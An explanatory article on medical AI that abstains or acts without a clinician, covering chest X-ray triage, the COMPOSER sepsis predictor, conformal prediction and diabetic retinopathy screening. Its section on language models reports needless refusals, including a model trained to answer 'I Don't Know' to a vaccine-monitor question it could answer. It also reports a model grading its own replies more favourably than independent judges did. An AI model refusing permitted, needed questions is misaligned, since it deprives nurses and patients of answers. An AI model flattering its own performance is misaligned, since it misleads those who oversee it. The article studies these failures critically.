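The Danish figures above have a similar problem. The program missed exactly the intended 0.1%, 1% and 2% of X-rays with significant findings, which suggests that the team chose the thresholds using the same images on which it counted the misses. A fairer test would set the thresholds on one group of patients and count the misses in another.

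Zero misses in a separate test would still leave some doubt about the true miss rate. If that rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no misses among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no misses among 290 patients, the miss rate could be as high as 3/290, or about 1%.

Whether a 1% rate of missed disease among cleared patients is low depends on how common the disease is. Ordinary breast screening finds cancer in roughly 0.6% of women, so a guarantee that no more than 1% of cleared women have cancer would be worthless, because a hospital could meet it by clearing women at random. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a program would need about 3,000 cleared women with no missed cancers. To show that it is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000.

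This comparison is too harsh on the program in one respect. Because 40% of the women in the study had cancer, 290 chosen at random would have included about 116 with the disease. A more informative estimate uses the study's 400 cancers, none of which fell below the cut-off. By the rule of three, the program might therefore miss up to 3/400, or 0.75%, of cancers. Among 100,000 women in ordinary screening, of whom 600 have cancer, it would then miss at most four or five and correctly clear about 48,000. That would be an excellent result, but it assumes that cancers and healthy breasts in ordinary screening look like those in the study, which may not be true because a sample in which 40% of women have cancer is unusual.

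### When the disease becomes rarer or more common

Because SA-ROC's targets are predictive values, a program that meets them at one hospital may fall short at another where the disease is rarer or more common. Studies of chest X-rays show how large the effect can be. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of AI that picks out normal X-rays without a radiologist. They worked out most of the underlying counts from published accuracy figures. Three of the studies compare as follows:

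| Where the X-rays came from | Share that were abnormal | Abnormal X-rays the AI missed | Cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| South Korean health checks | 11% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) | 18 of 2,526 (0.7%) |
| General population in India | 0.3% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 1,011 of 1,010,825 (0.1%) |

The program in Denmark missed the smallest share of abnormal X-rays, but its decisions to clear an image were the most likely to be wrong, because so many of the patients were ill. The program in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but 99.9% of all the X-rays it cleared were normal. The studies used different software and different definitions of "abnormal", so the table can't be used to rank the products.

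A target for negative predictive value offers little protection when the disease is rare. One example policy for high-volume screening in Kim and colleagues' paper requires a value of at least 99%. In a programme where 0.6% of women have cancer, a hospital could reach 99.4% by clearing every mammogram unread. Screening programmes would do better to limit the share of cancers missed.

When the disease is more common, a larger share of the cleared X-rays will be abnormal. This happens if a hospital sets a cut-off using patients sent by family doctors and then applies it to patients in a lung clinic. The rule-in zone becomes less reliable as the disease gets rarer, as with the flags for collapsed vertebrae. Kim and colleagues simulated prevalences from 1% to 40% and found that changes in prevalence affected the two mammography programs very differently, so they recommend checking the cut-offs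 at each site.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

The Danish hospital study in the table tested ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that issues reports on normal chest X-rays by itself. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, by Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), notes that ChestLink was the first program to receive a CE mark, which permits sale in the European Union, for this purpose. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, ChestLink caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays in the Danish study, while radiologists had caught 72.3% in their original reports. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%.

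That study used old images. The largest recent test on current patients in Britain's National Health Service was a silent trial, like the shadow-mode test planned for the AI Clinician. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a different program, Annalise CXR, on 63,083 X-rays at five NHS sites over 12 months. The program classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the AI disagreed with the radiologist's report and found 31 clinically significant misses.

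Storey and colleagues report a rate of significant misses of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. Among the 12,422 X-rays that the program would have removed from the radiologists' work, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. The second figure is more relevant to a patient whose X-ray the AI has cleared. It is also a minimum, because the experts reviewed only disagreements between the AI and the radiologist and would not have found anything that both missed.

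Smaller studies give similar rates. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes another comparison of ChestLink with clinicians' reports, in which the program cleared 9,821 X-rays, of which 15 (0.15%) had clinically significant abnormalities. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) studied a program called red dot at two NHS trusts for six weeks. It cleared 930 of 4,654 X-rays and was wrong about 36, but the auditing radiologists considered none of these errors significant. By the rule of three, zero significant errors in 930 X-rays is compatible with a rate of up to 0.32%, so this result does not contradict the others.

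The company behind red dot, where several of the researchers worked, had set a separate threshold for each trust using about 1,000 earlier X-rays. Using earlier X-rays avoids tuning and testing on the same images, although one trust's images were 16 months old when the program went live. For the study, the researchers readjusted both thresholds so that the program cleared exactly 20% of the X-rays. The published results therefore apply to slightly different settings from those the trusts had been using.

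Many of red dot's 36 mistakes were trivial. Ten involved long-standing features of the bones, such as old rib fractures, and nine involved poor-quality images. With a definition of "normal" closer to what the trusts' clinicians would use, the number fell to 22. Nash and colleagues point out that the profession has not agreed on a definition, so one company's "normal" may differ from another's. A correct "normal" can also mislead a doctor. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray looks like, and a program that analyses only the image cannot take that history into account.

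Vasilev and colleagues conclude that systems that clear X-rays as normal are ready for clinical practice. That seems premature, since only two of the 11 studies they reviewed followed current patients. In the Singapore study, about 5% of the cleared X-rays were abnormal. In the Moscow study, only 0.09% were abnormal and the program raised no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays, but that study was the reviewers' own.

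At the two trusts that used red dot, a radiologist checked every cleared X-ray, usually within 24 hours. This catches mistakes but uses up much of the time the program saves. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could read a random sample instead. If one in 400 cleared X-rays contains a serious miss, the sample would need about 1,200 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Nash and colleagues state that UK rules currently prohibit autonomous reporting because a human must sign off each report, although Smith and colleagues had described red dot as issuing authorised reports in 2023.

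In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received a CE mark for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the company's headline study had tested a different mode. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, Vara relies on a monitoring system that sets each site's threshold and tracks changes in the site's equipment. Ofonagoro (2026) explains in *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* that if a site's safety metrics move outside preset limits, autonomous clearing stops there and radiologists go back to reading every mammogram.

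A later analysis of the company's study, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI-supported mammography is safe and effective in real-world settings*, estimated that leaving the "normal" mammograms unread would reduce the reading workload by 56.7%. A clinic that had cut its staff to match would have 2.3 times as much reading to do if the AI stopped.

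## Abstaining on unfamiliar patients

The gray zone described above is a form of abstention, in which a model gives no output when its prediction is considered unreliable. Machine-learning researchers call this the reject option. Usually, the model abstains if a patient's score is close to the operating threshold and gives an output otherwise.

This is reasonable for patients who resemble those in the training data. If the model learned from hundreds of patients with scores near the threshold, and about half of them were ill, a new patient with such a score could easily be either. For patients unlike anyone in the data, distance from the threshold can be badly misleading. Imagine a model, trained only on adults, that estimates the risk of sepsis from heart rate alone:

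z = (heart rate − 110) / 10

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The threshold is a risk of 50%, which the formula gives at 110 beats per minute, and z measures the distance from it. An adult with a heart rate of 112 has an estimated risk of 55%, which is close enough to the threshold that the model abstains. A healthy newborn's heart beats about 140 times a minute. The formula gives a risk of 95% at that rate, so the model raises a confident false alarm. If someone types 1,400 by mistake, the estimate is almost exactly 100%. The formula extends the pattern found in adults to any number it receives, so the model can be most confident about the inputs that least resemble the adult data.

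Varshney and Alemzadeh point out this flaw and recommend that a person always examine a patient with a rare combination of characteristics. This requires the software to have a separate way to recognise such patients.

### Conformal prediction in four steps

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a model's probabilities into a set of answers that remain possible, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to language models answering medical exam questions. For a model that diagnoses sepsis, a common version works like this:

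1. Take some patients with known diagnoses whom the developers kept out of training. These are the calibration patients.
2. Give each of them an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis.
3. Choose a target, such as 90%, and find the cut-off that at least this share of the error scores do not exceed. (With few patients, the method rounds the cut-off upwards.)
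4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose there are nine calibration patients with error scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70. For a 90% target, the cut-off is the highest score, 0.70, so the method keeps any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30:

| New patient | Probability of sepsis | Probability of no sepsis | Answers kept |
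|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.15 | Sepsis |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | Both |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | No sepsis |

The model abstains on patient B because it can't exclude either answer. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest error score. There is therefore at most a one in ten chance that the new patient's error score is above 0.70, which would drop the correct diagnosis from the set. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will keep both answers for most patients.

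The guarantee holds only on average across all patients. Like a target for negative predictive value, it therefore offers little protection when the disease is rare. Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately on patients with and without the disease.

It also fails if new patients differ from the calibration patients, as they may at another hospital. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, tested models that predict deaths from sepsis using gene activity in the blood. Using data on 936 patients from four studies, they trained and calibrated each model on three studies and tested it on the fourth. Models that used 7,660 individual genes were generally better at predicting who would die, but models that used 50 summaries of related genes estimated their own uncertainty more reliably on the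 unfamiliar patients. A hospital may therefore have to give up some accuracy to get a model that abstains at the right times.

This version of the method does not solve the problem of the newborn either. The imaginary model gives the baby a 95% probability of sepsis, so the set contains only "sepsis" and the program does not abstain. To catch such cases, a program has to compare the patient directly with earlier patients.

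### How COMPOSER decides that a patient is unfamiliar

COMPOSER, a sepsis predictor, makes this comparison. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes its development at the University of California San Diego (UCSD). Every hour, COMPOSER takes in 40 items about a patient, including vital signs, laboratory results and age, and estimates the risk that sepsis will begin in the next 4 to 48 hours.

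It starts by reducing the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each one by a weight that is 1 when the measurement is new and approaches 0 as it ages:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α² × hours / 24)))

The program learns a separate α for each type of measurement. When α is 1, a day-old result has a weight of 0.54. A neural network then condenses the patient's data into a shorter list of numbers.

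COMPOSER compares this list with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates how atypical the new patient is, based on how closely the patient's numbers match those of the stored examples, and then works out:

p = (number of stored examples at least as atypical as the new patient) / (number of stored examples)

If p is above 0.05 for either set, the patient is familiar enough and the program calculates a risk score. Otherwise, it returns "indeterminate" instead. Suppose each set has 200 examples. A patient who is as typical as 6 of the sepsis examples (p = 0.03) and 20 of the others (p = 0.10) gets a score. If the patient were as typical as only 8 of the others (p = 0.04), the result would be "indeterminate".

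The team selected the stored examples by how much of their data was missing and how wrong the model had been about them. It looked for limits on both that worked well overall, giving extra weight to not missing sepsis. "Indeterminate" therefore means that a patient is unlike the cases the model handles well, possibly just because nobody has taken enough blood tests yet.

### Fewer false alarms in old records

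Shashikumar's team tested COMPOSER on intensive care and emergency patients from UCSD and Emory University. The full dataset, including training data, covered 515,720 patients. Among more than six million hourly assessments, the program abstained on roughly 20% of those without sepsis and 8% of those with it.

Declining to score one hour of a septic patient's stay does little harm if COMPOSER gives a score an hour later. The team therefore also counted the patients with sepsis for whom COMPOSER rejected every relevant hour. The median across the six patient groups was 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

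COMPOSER raised 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than the baseline models. In Emory's intensive care units, the rate fell from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient per hour. In a full 20-bed unit, that means fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six.

Shashikumar and colleagues credit the "indeterminate" label for this reduction, but their comparison can't establish that. The baseline at Emory was a plain neural network that lacked both the label and COMPOSER's way of discounting old measurements. Removing a fifth of the non-septic hours could cut false alarms by four fifths only if most of those alarms occurred in the removed hours. A fair test would compare COMPOSER with and without its familiarity check.

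Another published figure is hard to reconcile with an 85% reduction in false alarms. In the same Emory units, 24.3% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct, compared with 23.0% of the plain network's. If false alarms had fallen that much and correct alarms had stayed the same, about two thirds of COMPOSER's alarms would have been correct. Either correct alarms fell too, or the two figures are based on different ways of counting alarms.

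The researchers also admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. If a nurse takes "indeterminate" to mean "probably fine", abstaining has replaced a false alarm with false reassurance. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, and attaching advice to each group, such as ordering more laboratory tests.

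*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) turns a similar idea into a procedure. If the conformal set contains more than one answer, the system requests another type of data, and it stops when only one answer is left. If several answers remain after it has used every type of data, it cannot make a reliable prediction. This would help a patient whose blood tests are late, but a patient whose condition was absent from the training data would still have to rely on a doctor's judgment.

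### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

UCSD then deployed COMPOSER in two emergency departments. When the program flagged a patient as at risk, it alerted the nurse, who decided whether to call a doctor. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts per month. Nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half of the alerts and dismissed only about 6% without a response.

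After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 10.3% before. Using a statistical model of earlier trends, the researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. They therefore put the improvement at 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved over five months.

More than half of that improvement, 1.1 points, is a predicted rise in deaths that never happened. The observed drop was 0.8 points, or about nine fewer deaths among 1,152 patients. The prediction may have been right, since it accounted for changes in the patients and the seasons, but the result depends heavily on it. The fall in deaths was also statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, the city's "safety net" hospital.

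Some evidence suggests that the alerts helped. The full recommended package of sepsis care was given to 53.4% of patients, against a predicted 48.4%, and the hospitals had no other quality improvement projects at the time. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor, although nurses probably did this most often for patients who already looked infected.

Still, a before-and-after study can't separate the program's effect from the effects of other changes at the time, including the extra attention that any new sepsis project brings. Both departments switched to COMPOSER, so the study had no comparison group from the same months.

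Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study could not show that abstention was the reason, because every patient after the launch had the version that abstains. Abstaining is mainly meant to spare people without sepsis from false alarms, but the study included only people with sepsis, so it did not measure, for example, whether others received unnecessary antibiotics. Abstention may have helped indirectly if nurses took the alerts more seriously because there were so few. To find out, a hospital would have to assign some wards or weeks at random to a version without the familiarity check.

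### Asking a language model about uncertain cases

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a second check for cases near the alert threshold. The original program raised an alert at a score of 0.6, while the new one does so automatically only above 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a large language model reads the patient's notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a suspected bacterial infection. A separate calculator uses these signs to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

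The team ran this version silently on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024:

| | Original COMPOSER | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

These figures favour the new system because the team counted correct alarms more loosely than false ones. An alarm counted as correct if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five for a patient who had it, but as false only if sepsis ranked first for a patient who did not. If sepsis ranked third for a patient with pancreatitis, the system could therefore raise an alert in practice that is not among the false alarms in the table. However, two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so many of those alerts might have been useful.

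COMPOSER-LLM uses its language model to review notes only for patients whose scores are close to the threshold. It still rejects unfamiliar patients, without this review.

When a program is unsure about a patient who is fairly well, the patient may sometimes be able to wait for more tests. In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) used COMPOSER and another model to sort 34,087 patients with suspected sepsis by risk. Among those with lower sepsis scores and little risk of shock (dangerously low blood pressure), death rates were similar whether or not antibiotics were given within three hours. But these patients had all received scores, and the finding may not hold for patients whom COMPOSER rejects.

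Although there seems to be no randomised trial of COMPOSER itself, UCSD has since run one of another AI system in sepsis care. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* assigned 66 emergency physicians to receive either quick feedback from a language model on how well they had treated sepsis or the usual feedback. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026) reports that AI made these assessments faster and more efficient.

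### Learning when a doctor would do better

The methods so far consider only how reliable the model is. If the doctor who takes over is even more likely to be wrong, abstaining makes things worse. In an approach called learning to defer, developers train a system on past cases for which they know both the correct diagnosis and what a doctor decided. The system estimates both error rates for each new patient and hands the case over if:

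chance that the doctor is wrong + cost of the doctor's time < chance that the model is wrong

Suppose the developers would accept up to 2 percentage points more error to save the doctor's time. For one patient, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the doctor 30%, so the model should answer even though it is quite unsure. For another, the model has a 4% chance of being wrong and the doctor 1%. The doctor should decide, because the 3-point difference is more than the developers would accept. A simple reject option would probably get both cases wrong, abstaining on the first patient and answering for the second.

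The doctor's error rate is hard to estimate. Hospitals often lack a reliable final diagnosis to compare with the doctor's decision, and the doctor on duty may be less experienced or much busier than those in the records. A doctor who sees only the cases the system passes on may also perform differently from one who sees every patient. For an unfamiliar patient, the system has no good basis for estimating its own error rate or the doctor's, so it would still need a check like COMPOSER's.

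### Language models that answer anyway

General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, can abstain with a reply such as "I don't know" or a request for more information. Several studies from 2026 tested whether the models abstain when they should, and in most of these studies the models usually answered anyway.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 models on sets of medical questions, including difficult real cases from a medical journal. They replaced the correct answer to each question with an option to abstain. When three wrong answers were also listed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abstained in just over 50% of the journal cases if the option read "None of the Above", 25% if it read "I don't know", and 20% if it read "I need assistance". A model picking one of the four options at random would have abstained in 25% of cases.

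The wording should not have mattered, since abstaining was the only acceptable choice in all three versions. Larger models were better at finding the right answer when it was there, but their ability to abstain did not improve as much. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because training on human feedback rewards models for being helpful, but their experiment did not test this.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested how often models chose "insufficient information" when the correct answer was missing from the options. GPT-5 did so in 19% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 38%.

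These tests are partly artificial, because exam questions normally include a right answer among the options. Machcha's team came closer to ordinary practice by deleting important details from the questions. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was right for 78% of the altered questions they labelled. The model they checked abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should. When it did abstain, they agreed 71% of the time. Across the models in the study, adding an option to abstain raised uncertainty much more than deleting details did, so the models reacted more to the format of the question than to the missing facts.

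In a real consultation, a patient may leave out a critical fact, such as the sudden onset of a headache, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that leading models did not become more cautious as patients gave less information across 1,000 simulated headache consultations.

Some more recent models did better. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 exam questions. With the patient description removed, the models picked a diagnosis or treatment in only 10% to 20% of cases. Part of the improvement may come from the instructions, which told the models that one option might indicate a lack of information, a hint they would not get from a patient typing a question into a chatbot.

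Afrasyab also cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Models from the other three companies judged each model's replies, and the share they rated overconfident ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5's rate was 30% by this measure but only 14% when it graded its own replies. Two independent clinicians reviewed a sample of 50 replies and found 52% and 70% of them suitably cautious, while the four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. The study is small, and some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely. Even so, a company that uses its own model to check how cautious that model is will probably get too favourable a result.

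In tests on psychiatric cases, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found that prompts telling a model to be more careful replaced premature diagnoses with needless abstentions. Training can have the same effect. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a model learned to answer "I Don't Know" when asked what the colours on a vaccine vial's heat monitor indicate. The paper presents this as a success, but the correct answer was among the options, and a nurse about to give the vaccine would need it.

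Models may also abstain with the wrong patients. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* tested whether models would put a number on the words doctors use for probability. They often declined, especially when the question sounded anxious or the illness was severe. The researchers note that anxious or severely ill patients are more likely to look for health information online.

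## Sending unreadable eye images to a specialist

AI systems that screen for diabetic retinopathy routinely abstain, and clinics have tried this on hundreds of thousands of patients. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, often without symptoms at first. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, note that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, go blind within five years. Laser treatment and injections greatly reduce that risk.

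Health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes at regular intervals to look for early damage. England's programme screens more than two million people a year. Staff use drops to widen (dilate) the pupils, and trained graders read the photographs. According to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, by 2009–10 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades. Many poorer countries have too few specialists to copy this. An AI program can grade a photograph within seconds, so a nurse can give the patient a result on the spot.

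### A quality check before the diagnosis

Most of these programs follow the same steps:

1. A nurse or technician photographs the retina of each eye.
2. Software checks whether the image is clear enough to support a diagnosis.
3. If it is, the AI grades the disease. If the image is ungradable, the operator may try again.
4. The clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist if the AI finds disease above a set severity, or if there is still no usable image.

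The safe state in this design is referral, because the clinic treats an eye it cannot assess as possibly diseased. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) supports that choice. This German study tested IDx-DR, the first FDA-approved autonomous program for diabetic retinopathy, on 1,716 patients at a diabetes centre. Eye doctors also examined every patient through dilated pupils. IDx-DR rejected the images of 438 patients, and another 133 had too few images or none, so 571 got no result. The published percentages imply that 130 of these 571 (23%) had retinopathy serious enough to refer, compared with 183 of the 1,145 patients (16%) who did get a result.

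How good IDx-DR looks depends on what happens to those 130 people. It found 165 of the 183 cases among patients with a result, a sensitivity of 90%. If no result counts as a miss, it found 165 of 313, or 53%. If all 130 go on to see a specialist, the clinic finds 295 of 313, or 94%. Many studies leave ungradable images out of their accuracy figures. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of AI for another retinal disease, warns that this can inflate the figures.

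The quality check has its own threshold. A stricter threshold helps stop the AI from grading unreliable images, but it also rejects more images that a person could read. The developers of Google's program, ARDA, chose a strict setting to protect diagnostic accuracy. In Brant and colleagues' study of 4,537 photographs from Indian clinics, ARDA classed 20.9% as ungradable for retinopathy, while expert graders classed 13.1% that way. Among patients over 60, ARDA's figure was 32.5%.

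A single pass-or-fail verdict is also crude, because blur often affects only part of an image and different diseases appear in different places. *FunPiQ* (2026), a set of retinal photographs for testing quality checks, therefore marks quality pixel by pixel. In one older collection, experts considered some "bad" images good enough for glaucoma screening. A check that located the blur could accept an image if the relevant parts were sharp, though nobody seems to have tried this on patients yet.

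### Rejected images in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's program at 11 clinics in Thailand. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

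Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some lost time retaking or editing it. The program ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in its first two hours.

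Before the AI was introduced, nurses sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply but could at least try to read a dim photograph while the patient stayed at home. With the AI, patients with dim photographs had to travel, so the fallback was worse for them than the routine it had replaced. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* explains that the team then changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

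*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger Thai study, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Nine primary care sites referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), ungradable images or poor eyesight. According to Retinal Physician, between 8% and 39% of images were rejected. As a safety mechanism, retina specialists re-read every image. The AI detected 91.4% of the patients with sight-threatening disease and the specialists detected 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

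The specialists also thought that the AI referred too many people. In *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of 18 studies, Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists who re-read the images considered referral justified for only 387 of 602 referred images (64%). A separate panel considered it justified for 236 of 409 (58%). Re-reading every image is a strong safeguard for a trial, but a country that adopts AI because it has too few specialists can't sustain it.

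### When the check accepts almost everything

A health centre in Moga, in the Indian state of Punjab, had the opposite problem. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compared an Indian company's AI program with human graders on 686 eyes. The graders found 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataract, a clouding of the lens that blocks the view of the retina. The AI accepted 46 of the 50, including all 21 with cataract.

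A patient whose retina the camera never properly captured can go home with a normal result. This failure is harder to notice than the one in Thailand, because nobody complains about a result that arrives promptly. The program also missed disease in eyes with readable images. It detected 79% of eyes with retinopathy that needed referral and 26.5% of eyes with macular oedema. For retinopathy of any severity, Duggal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%, but the AI flagged only 124 eyes and the graders 189, so its sensitivity cannot have been above 66%. The sensitivity and specificity figures were probably swapped.

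*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested a program at ten Danish general practices. The program can return a grey result for insufficient image quality, and staff had instructions to retake the photograph if it did. It never returned one, although human checkers judged 68 images (18.6%) ungradable. The program found 14 of the 19 eyes with retinopathy across all images, and 12 of 15 when the ungradable images were excluded. It therefore missed two of the four diseased eyes with ungradable images, but four eyes are too few to establish a rate.

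### From 205 referrals to 377

Tran and colleagues found that the share of ungradable images ranged from 3% to 24% in three studies, and in a fourth the AI rejected 36% where an eye doctor rejected 16%. To see what this means for a specialist clinic, suppose that a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 10% have the disease, with an AI that has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Of the people with usable images, the AI flags 18%: nine in every 100 correctly and nine by mistake. If U people have ungradable images and the programme refers them all, then:

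referrals = U + 0.18 × (1,000 − U)

| | 3% ungradable | 24% ungradable |
|---|---|---|
| Referred because the image is ungradable | 30 | 240 |
| Referred because the AI flagged disease | 175 | 137 |
| Total referrals | 205 | 377 |
| Referred people who have the disease | 90 | 92 |
| People with the disease sent home | 10 | 8 |

On paper, the programme with the worse photographs is slightly safer, because it sends home fewer people with the disease. It needs 172 more appointments to find two more cases. (The table assumes that people with ungradable images are no more likely to be ill than the rest. In Germany they were, which would make those appointments more worthwhile.)

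Suppose the specialist clinic has only 200 appointments and fills them in no particular order. With 3% ungradable, it sees about 88 of the people with the disease. With 24%, it sees about 49, because patients with blurred photographs take up places that patients with visible disease needed. Seeing the flagged patients first would raise the 49 to about 75, but would leave most of the ungradable group unexamined.

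Referrals can quickly exceed what specialists can handle, as they might have in Thailand. At the time of the first study, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes, around 200 retinal specialists and a goal of screening 60% of people with diabetes each year. If the clinics had met the goal and referred 31.5% of those screened, each specialist would have received more than 4,000 new patients a year, or about 17 every working day. Other eye doctors could have seen some of them, but the specialists also had existing patients to treat.

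In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the later Thai study, Yuan and Lee (2022) warn that specialist care may be unavailable even if the AI increases screening and more patients follow its advice. Retinal Physician cites long-standing criteria for screening programmes that require facilities for diagnosis and treatment to exist before screening begins.

### Patients who never reach the specialist

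Even where appointments exist, many patients do not go. In Moga, the programme referred 64 people, and only nine are known to have gone. Five of those nine went to places that had no eye care, so only four are known to have reached the safe state. The researchers could contact only 28 of the 64, so others may have gone too. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

In *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) followed people aged 60 and over in Punjab, some of them at the same health centre. Of the 159 people referred, 23 (14.5%) went. The COVID-19 pandemic closed some facilities during the study, but patients and staff also described causes that would outlast it, such as the cost, the journey and not knowing what retinopathy was. In an Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based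 opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, nine of 28 referrals were for ungradable images. The team reached 15 of the 28 patients, and nine of those 15 had seen an eye care provider. The most common reason given for not going was forgetting the advice.

In a study in Liberia, the patients most in need of screening were the hardest to photograph. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a smartphone-based camera on hospital outpatients, most of whom did not have diabetes. They first excluded 232 people whose eyes they could not photograph, mainly because of dense cataract. Of the remaining patients, 12% had no gradable eye, compared with 35% of the 80 with known diabetes. The team referred 739 people for unusable images or other eye problems, and 218 (29.5%) attended. One of them had retinopathy that the ungradable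 photograph had hidden, and there may be other cases among the 521 who did not attend.

AI may improve attendance, since patients learn the result while still in the room. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six studies and found that referred patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend with AI-assisted screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate the evidence as low-certainty, partly because several programmes also introduced reminders, phone calls or education.

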